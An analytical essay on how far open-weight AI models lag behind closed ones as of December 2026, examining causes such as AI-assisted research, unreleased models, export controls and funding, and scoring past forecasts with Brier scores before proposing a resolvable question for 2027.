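The most striking evidence comes from pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's measurements for 13 models, using text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses them for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely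 tokens the model is choosing between. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

AI-assisted research is only one possible cause of the sudden fall in loss. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this account, the fall came from delayed human work and unused computing power, and need not continue at the same rate.

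A fall in loss is also a poor guide to closed models' lead over open ones. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written news item checked by an editor, the ECI shows no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output.

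The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect is very recent or the company and Kavukcuoglu were applying different standards.

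A large speed-up by closed developers alone would have widened the lag. Suppose they had doubled their pace in February 2026, when open developers were four months behind, and open developers had continued at the old pace. Open developers would have reached February's closed frontier in June. By December they would have made another six months of progress at the old pace, which closed developers would have made in the three months from February to May. Open developers would therefore have been seven months behind, but Raschka measured a lag of only three months in early December. Either closed developers did not speed up that much, or open developers sped up too.

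The same calculation shows why a more recent speed-up could go unnoticed. When closed developers accelerate, the score gap grows immediately, but the lag in months doesn't change until open developers reach the level at which the acceleration began. On the Progress Index, the closed frontier rose more than twice as fast between September and December as in the previous three months. With a lag of about three months, the number of months would only begin to change in December.

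How long such a lead would last depends on its source. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reaction attributing much of the acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of compute. Other developers can eventually copy efficient methods, though perhaps not as fast as an AI-assisted laboratory finds new ones.

Closed developers might also deliberately slow down. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they are better able to understand and monitor AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but saw drawbacks in using loss to set the limits. If the leading closed developers stopped at a limit and open developers did not, the lag would shrink.

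### Models that laboratories have not released

Public comparisons leave out models that laboratories have finished but not released. This makes the lag look too short if closed developers hold their models back for longer than open developers do:

real lag = public lag + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

Estimates of how long closed developers wait to release a finished model vary widely. Cloutier and colleagues' upper estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 114 days. If that delay was still typical in December and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as it was ready, the real lag would have been 207 days rather than the 93 days between releases.

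*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), another LessWrong post, gives a much shorter estimate, based on a METR graph of Anthropic's public and unreleased models. Two internal versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, equivalent to about three weeks of progress. Adding three weeks would make Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag just under four months. But dprkay thinks these were different versions of the same underlying models. If so, the scores are little help in estimating how far ahead a new generation might be.

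If developers always waited the same time before releasing closed models, public comparisons would understate the lag but still show its trend correctly. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days before release, so if the delay for Fable 5 is typical, delays have shortened since 2023. Shorter delays bring closed models into public comparisons sooner, so the real lag would have narrowed more than those comparisons show.

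The delays could also lengthen. Lambert (2026), in *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, suggests that laboratories may wait longer to release their best models through programming interfaces (APIs), to protect them from distillation. Open models would then seem to be catching up because closed developers were holding their best models back from the public.

### Developers that stop releasing weights

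A company that reached the frontier would need the attention from publishing weights less, and could lose more by giving its model away. According to Interconnects, most Chinese laboratories share OpenAI and Anthropic's basic aim of building the best model they can, and turned to open release for practical reasons.

Meta partly fits this account. It built its reputation in AI on the open-weight Llama models, but in October 2026 it kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed and released weights only for the weaker Muse Spark Open. Reaching the frontier can't be the only reason, though, because Meta had also kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed, and in July Interconnects ranked that model below two Chinese open-weight ones.

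Alibaba had usually offered its largest Qwen models only through its cloud service. But recently, just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Alibaba said it would publish the 2.4 trillion weights of Qwen 3.8. Competition from Kimi K3, also an open model, may have made a closed model harder to sell.

Keeping a model closed also affects the lag only if the model is better than the open ones. On the ECI, Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max of September 2025 scored 145.3, the same as the open-weight Qwen3 model the company released in July. Keeping Qwen3-Max closed therefore made no measurable difference to the lag, although its score is uncertain by several points.

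If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, the best open-weight model on 3 December would probably have been Amazon's Ergo, and the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93. One company's decision would have nearly doubled the lag without any change in what closed developers could do.

Brand says that revenue-sharing licences are becoming common, and that more developers now keep a model to themselves for a few weeks before publishing its weights. The delay adds an equal amount to open models' lag, but the licences don't add to it and could help pay for the next open model.

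### Government restrictions

American agencies want to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' outputs, a practice called distillation. An expert told O'Brien of the Associated Press that sharing information with each other could help laboratories distinguish distillation from the huge volume of legitimate requests. A House committee has recommended considering DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, according to The Edge Singapore.

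Zhipu is already on the blacklist but still released GLM-5.3, which American government testers judged the most capable open-weight model in cyber security at the time (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Lambert doesn't expect rules on distillation to decide the balance between open and closed models. He thinks Kimi K3 was too good for distillation to have played more than a relatively small part.

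**Using Chinese models.** *Washington confronts China’s open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in July the White House was considering a response to the spread of Chinese open models. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report after a seven-month investigation. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026).

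Chinese developers would lose attention and some hosting revenue under a ban, but companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash weren't paying them anyway. A ban also wouldn't make published models less capable. The American open-weight initiative that the chairmen called for could even shorten the lag, since an American open-weight model counts as much as a Chinese one.

**Releasing weights.** China could do more than the United States to lengthen open models' lag, because most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. Its Commerce Ministry has met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss export controls on both open and closed models, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the options ranged from simple registration to keeping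 the most capable future models inside China, and that officials had made no decision by July.

China's actions so far suggest that it won't forbid open-weight releases. In July Xi Jinping publicly committed the country to open-source AI. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Moonshot then published Kimi K3's weights a day early. Moonshot published the weights of the stronger K3.1 Pro in November. If China did forbid such releases, the best new open-weight models would come from companies such as Amazon, Meta and Mistral. With Ergo as the best of them, open-weight models would lag closed ones by about six months.

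Lambert doubts that any single country can stop open models for long. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of customers, so he expects another government to pay to train one and release it.

### Lambert's economic argument

Lambert thinks the future gap depends more on money than on technical ability. Open-weight laboratories have enough talent and compute to keep pace on established benchmarks, but each generation costs more, and only a company with substantial revenue can keep raising the money. He therefore thinks the main question is whether customers will keep paying much more for the best closed models, as they have so far for coding agents. If they do, closed developers can reinvest the profits, while open-weight developers have to compete with every company that hosts their models.

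Cheap open models also reduce the profits that OpenAI and Anthropic can reinvest, and may make investors less willing to fund them. Lambert accepts this but doesn't expect it to stop the two companies from being among the most valuable in the world.

Open-weight developers' finances look fragile. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models and, like Airbnb, had paid their developers nothing. Brand doubts that licence revenue from Ergo will matter to a company as large as Amazon. After Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, Lambert wrote that the company's generous funding of open models would very likely dry up.

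Other sources of money may last longer. The House chairmen say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks it is probably impossible to work out fully how much Chinese laboratories depend on the state. Hosting open models is also profitable while chips are scarce, but much of the profit goes to the hosts.

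Money alone doesn't produce a leading model either. Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, argues that talent is the real constraint. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have all regularly fallen behind the best Chinese laboratories while spending more. Lambert agrees that an organisation with billions of dollars and good people can still fail. His argument therefore seems to be that money is necessary for staying near the frontier but not sufficient.

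That part of the argument is still untested. Lambert himself wrote in the spring that economic pressure had not yet affected the scaling of open models in general. He expects a funding problem to show up in a developer's models three to nine months later, so a developer's good scores today don't prove that its funding is secure.

### What would show that the lag is widening

Most of these reasons predict different patterns, so future measurements could help to separate them.

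| Reason | Effect on the lag | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | Constant if the ratio between the two sides is stable; longer if it grows | The lag grows along with the compute ratio |
| Export controls | Longer if Chinese developers lose access to chips | Chinese open-weight models fall back while American ones do not |
| Private data and practice tasks | Constant in coding; longer in fields with little public data | On private tests, the lag grows in law or medicine but not in coding |
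| AI-assisted research | Longer if open developers don't speed up as much | The score gap widens first, and the lag in months follows |
| Unreleased models | A constant hidden addition, unless delays change | Developers publish the dates on which they finish training |
| Withdrawal from open release | A sudden increase | A leading open-weight developer keeps its best model closed, and no rival publishes an equal one |
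| Limits on distillation | Longer if open developers depend on it | Open models fall back soon after closed developers block it effectively |
| Limits on using Chinese models | Little direct effect; longer if developers lose needed income | Chinese developers cut their training budgets after losing foreign customers |
| Lack of money | Longer, after a delay | Open-weight developers train fewer large models, and their scores fall behind some months later |

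## Scoring the 2023 judgements and making a forecast that can be checked

The British government's 2023 judgements are now old enough to check. Scoring a forecast means turning it into a yes-or-no question, setting a deadline and looking up what happened. Annex B's forecast about open models has a probability and something like a deadline, but Annex A's has neither.

### Did an open model take the lead by 2025?

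In Annex B, the UK government gave open models a 10–20% chance of being more capable than the leading commercial models "by 2025". As a question, this becomes: did any open-weight model score above every closed model on a general index before the deadline? The deadline could be the start of 2025, April 2025 (18 months after publication) or the end of the year. These were the leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at each date:

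| Deadline | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Closed lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | o1 (142.8) | DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | 9.7 |
| 25 April 2025 | o3 (146.8) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.3) | 7.4 |
| 31 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | Qwen3-235B (145.3) | 8.7 |

The 2025 rows use scores Epoch AI published around the end of that year, and the first row uses its May 2026 edition. The answer is no at every deadline. By the end of 2025, even the bottom of Gemini 3 Pro's uncertainty interval (151.5) was above the top of Qwen3's (148.4).

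An open model could still have led for a few weeks between these dates. The closest any came was in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored within two points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gap smaller than the likely error in the scores. But FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) concludes that no open-weight model had ever ranked first outright on a broad index, although some had led narrow tests or briefly tied.

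The end of 2025 is the most natural deadline, because the government limited its whole analysis to a "time horizon to 2025". It is also the hardest test of the forecast, since it gives open models the most time.

### What the score is worth

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

$$B=(p-o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. No open model took the lead, so a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and one of 20% scores 0.04.

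Those are good scores, but one result is very weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Suppose one person had said 15% and another 40%. They would have given open models an 85% and a 60% chance of staying behind, so the result favours the first person by only 1.4 to 1. It would take nine independent forecasts like this, all with the answer no, to favour the first person by more than 20 to 1.

In Annex B, the government also thought it "unlikely" (25–35%) that the pace of AI development would slow, and equally unlikely that AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. Frontier progress on the ECI was more than twice as fast from late 2024 as before. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve the testing firm Irregular's long attack scenarios. If neither event happened, as this evidence suggests, each forecast scores between 0.06 and 0.12. These scores are worse than the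 open-model forecast's only because the government was less sure. Three forecasts are far too few to judge the government's forecasting.

Some people made bolder forecasts and did worse. Eleven days before the annexes appeared, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote, "Open source AI models will soon become unbeatable. Period." Manifold's *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?*, a question on a play-money prediction market, resolved to no at the end of 2025. The bar was high, because open models had to be decisively more powerful or more cost-efficient. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* quotes a forecast that erred in the other direction, predicting "far more divergence" between open and closed models because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods. The essay replies that open models were only about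 a year behind and seemed to be gaining, and the gap is now smaller than that.

### Four meanings of "catch up"

Annex A's judgement, that open models "would not catch up with the Frontier labs", is right or wrong depending on what "catch up" means.

| Meaning | Test | Had open models caught up by 3 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Equalling the leader | As good as the best closed model on the same day | No, 31 points behind on the Progress Index |
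| Staying close behind | Less than a year behind | Yes, on all the main general measures |
| Staying very close behind | Less than three months behind | Yes at Kimi K3.1 Pro's release (64 days), no by 3 December (93 days) |
| Passing a fixed level | Better than the original GPT-4 | Yes, since July 2024 |

On the first meaning, which best fits the experts' words, they have been right so far. The ECI leads to the same conclusion as the Progress Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the ECI's two leading models in November 2026 were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both closed. But because the experts set no deadline, their judgement can never be finally confirmed, though a single open model in first place would refute it. They also gave no probability, so we can't calculate a Brier score.

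The fixed level was the easiest to reach. In September 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus opened *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023), which asked whether a model as good as the original GPT-4 would be available to download before 2025. The question resolved to yes.

Even a forecast about reaching a fixed level needs careful rules. Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* was to compare average scores on three named tests. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4 on two of them, with 88.6% against 86.4% on MMLU and 96.9% against 96.3% on a set of school science questions. Meta hadn't reported the third score because of possible contamination, so the person running the market dropped that test and resolved the question to yes. *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?*, also on Manifold, left the number of benchmarks to be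 specified later and ended without an answer.

The word "frontier" causes even more trouble. Two weeks before the annexes came out, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, asked Metaculus users about several different years. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, even though the best open model at the start of 2025 was almost ten ECI points behind o1. The question evidently defined "frontier" more loosely than first place, or used a different measure. Metaculus later annulled the question for 2026.

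In late 2024, Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* showed 15% for 2025, apparently the users' combined forecast. That is also the middle of the range the British government gave for its own question. A forecast of 15% scores 0.02 if the answer is no, as it was for Annex B, and 0.72 if it is yes, as it was on Metaculus. Much of what looks like good or bad judgement here therefore comes from how each question was defined.

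### Were the reasons right?

The experts' assumptions about who would build the best models were largely correct. The UK government named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as likely frontier developers, and those four companies make the leading closed models of December 2026. Training costs have kept rising, and universities are still far from the frontier.

GO-Science mistakenly treated open models as mainly the work of people without money. Most of the strong ones have come from companies that could afford large training runs, though not the largest. GO-Science allowed for this only for Meta, which now keeps its best model closed. It did not allow for the Chinese companies that have replaced Meta in releasing strong open models.

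The experts also put too much weight on compute. Open models are months behind, whereas the government's 2023 figure for efficiency gains implied a lag of three years or more. GO-Science's caveat that cheaper methods "could alter this dynamic" was one of the most useful sentences in the annex, though it didn't mention reinforcement learning for reasoning or large-scale distillation.

So the experts were right that a gap would remain, but their reasons suggested a much bigger one.

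### The forecast for 3 December 2026

The most precise recent forecast came from Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Dborin, a founder of the company Doubleword, wrote it about six months before that date, and not entirely seriously. For the best open-weight model at each point in time, he measured how long ago closed models had reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. This lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. He fitted a straight line to it and extended the line to zero, which it reached around 3 December.

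It didn't happen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still three months behind on that day, by Raschka's figures. The newest major open release, Amazon's Ergo, was two days old and about six months behind.

For a few days in October the forecast had looked better. Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights weren't out yet, was within three points of the lead on the Intelligence Index and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index, with 60% of the weight on tests with private questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 still led with 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 55 to 46, so the gap grew from three points to 12 although the models hadn't changed. This confirms the score EconoTimes later gave for K3.1 Pro, which had looked as if it might belong to the older Kimi K3. By 17 November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 62 but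 ranked only second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

That was at least the second change to the index since Dborin drew his line. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had added two tests of office work and long documents and removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had mastered it. A forecast about an index therefore needs a rule for what happens when the index changes.

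A straight line would have been a poor guide even on a fixed scale, because its slope depends so much on where it starts, as Raschka's release-day lags show. Each line below ends at Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026.

| Line starts at | Lag at that release | Line reaches zero in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 71 days | 2047 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days | July 2028 |
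| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days | May 2027 |

Extrapolating a straight line also assumes that the last month of lag is as easy to remove as the first. Open developers can cut their lag from five months to three by copying closed models' methods faster. But to cut it to zero, they have to release something better than any closed model on sale, which they can't do by copying alone. The line then continues to negative lags, which have no meaning when the lag is counted back to the first closed model with the same score.

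Dborin knew that the line was weak. He repeated the analysis on 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The coding lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags had grown moderately. *How far behind are open models?*, the study of 17 benchmarks, also found no steady narrowing. Using Dborin's flat line instead of his headline would have given a forecast of about five months for December, which is only slightly closer to Raschka's three months than the headline's zero.

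### Lambert's bets

In his mid-2026 list of bets in Interconnects, Lambert predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would run into funding difficulties first, "as soon as later this year", and that the effect on their models would show three to nine months later. If funding tightened in December 2026, their models should start to fall behind between March and September 2027. He also expected American open models to start slowly regaining adoption in early 2027, and American closed laboratories to draw clearly ahead in capability.

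It's too early to score most of this. Moonshot did stop taking new subscriptions within days of announcing Kimi K3, but *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) attributes this to demand that exceeded the company's computing capacity. A company can run short of chips without running short of money, and strong demand may help Moonshot raise more.

Lambert's prediction that closed laboratories will draw ahead is the hardest to check, because Lambert gave neither a measure nor a probability. Lambert could cite the 12-point gap on version 5 of the Intelligence Index as support, while a critic could cite Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag as evidence against it.

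### Questions that are still open

Several existing questions about open models will resolve over the next few years, though not all of them will be informative.

FutureSearch gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will be first on a major general index for at least a quarter of the days in 2027, with ties counting as half days. It puts the chance of an open model reaching first place at all at 35–45%. The difference is reasonable because the median lead at the frontier lasts only about seven weeks, and a quarter of the year is 13 weeks.

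Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* is a prediction market on how far the best open model will be behind the best closed one in 2027. It copies a question that the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote in 2024, when he put the delay at two years. The market's expected answer is 9.3 months, but very few people have traded on it. The rules are clear about release dates but require only that the models match on average "across a diverse range of benchmarks". In 2026, that standard could have given a delay of two months on the Progress Index or eight to ten months on private tests.

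Two other Manifold questions are probably too easy. *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* asks whether the gap will be at most seven percentage points at the end of 2026. The gap was 8.3 points when the question was written. The best models have since mastered the test, so a small gap would be weak evidence of which models are better. *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* requires an open model to beat Opus 4.5 in only one major benchmark category.

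The few traders on *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*, also on Manifold, put the chance at 75%, but a commenter objected that open models were not a year behind in the first place. The evidence from 2026 supports the commenter. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* discusses a prediction that a Chinese laboratory will take the lead on a major leaderboard. That wouldn't settle whether the gap between open and closed models is narrowing either, since the laboratory could do it with a closed model.

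### A question for the end of 2027

A better question would be: *on 31 December 2027, will the best open-weight model be no more than 90 days behind closed models?* It needs these rules:

- **Scale.** Use the scores on version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index as they stand on 31 January 2028, which gives the firm a month to test December's releases. Take each model's highest-scoring effort setting. If the firm has withdrawn version 1, use its successor, provided that it still covers models from 2026. Otherwise the question is void.
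- **Open-weight models.** Count every model whose full weights anyone could download by 31 December 2027, whatever its licence or country. A promise to publish the weights isn't enough.
- **Closed models.** Count every model that the general public could use by that date and whose weights the developer had not published. Leave out previews for selected organisations.
- **Pairing.** Take the open-weight model with the highest score and find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, ignoring uncertainty intervals. The lag is the number of days from that closed model's release to 31 December 2027. If no closed model scored as high, the lag is zero.
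- **Missing scores.** Leave out any model without a score. If no open-weight model from the second half of 2027 has one, the question is void.

The last rule is crude, because an untested model might have changed the answer, but the alternative is to guess how that model would have performed. In a discussion of *How far behind are open models?*, one of the researchers accepted that some of the study's pairings might be "judgement calls" of this kind. Such calls are fine in research, but a forecast question should have the same answer whoever resolves it.

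The pairing rule matters most. If the lag is counted to a fixed date, 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind and the answer would be no. In Carlini's question, the lag is counted only to the open model's release, so the same models, scores and index give 64 days and the answer would be yes. Both rules are reasonable. Carlini's measures how quickly open developers reproduce a closed model's abilities, while counting to a fixed date measures how old the best downloadable model's abilities are on that day.

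Counting the lag to a fixed date makes a yes much less likely, because an open model that is 64 days behind on release stays within the 90-day limit for only 26 more days. A yes at the end of 2027 would need either a release as strong as Kimi K3.1 Pro in December or a slightly older model with an even smaller lag on release. A probability of about 20% seems reasonable. That forecast will score 0.04 if the answer is no and 0.64 if it is yes.
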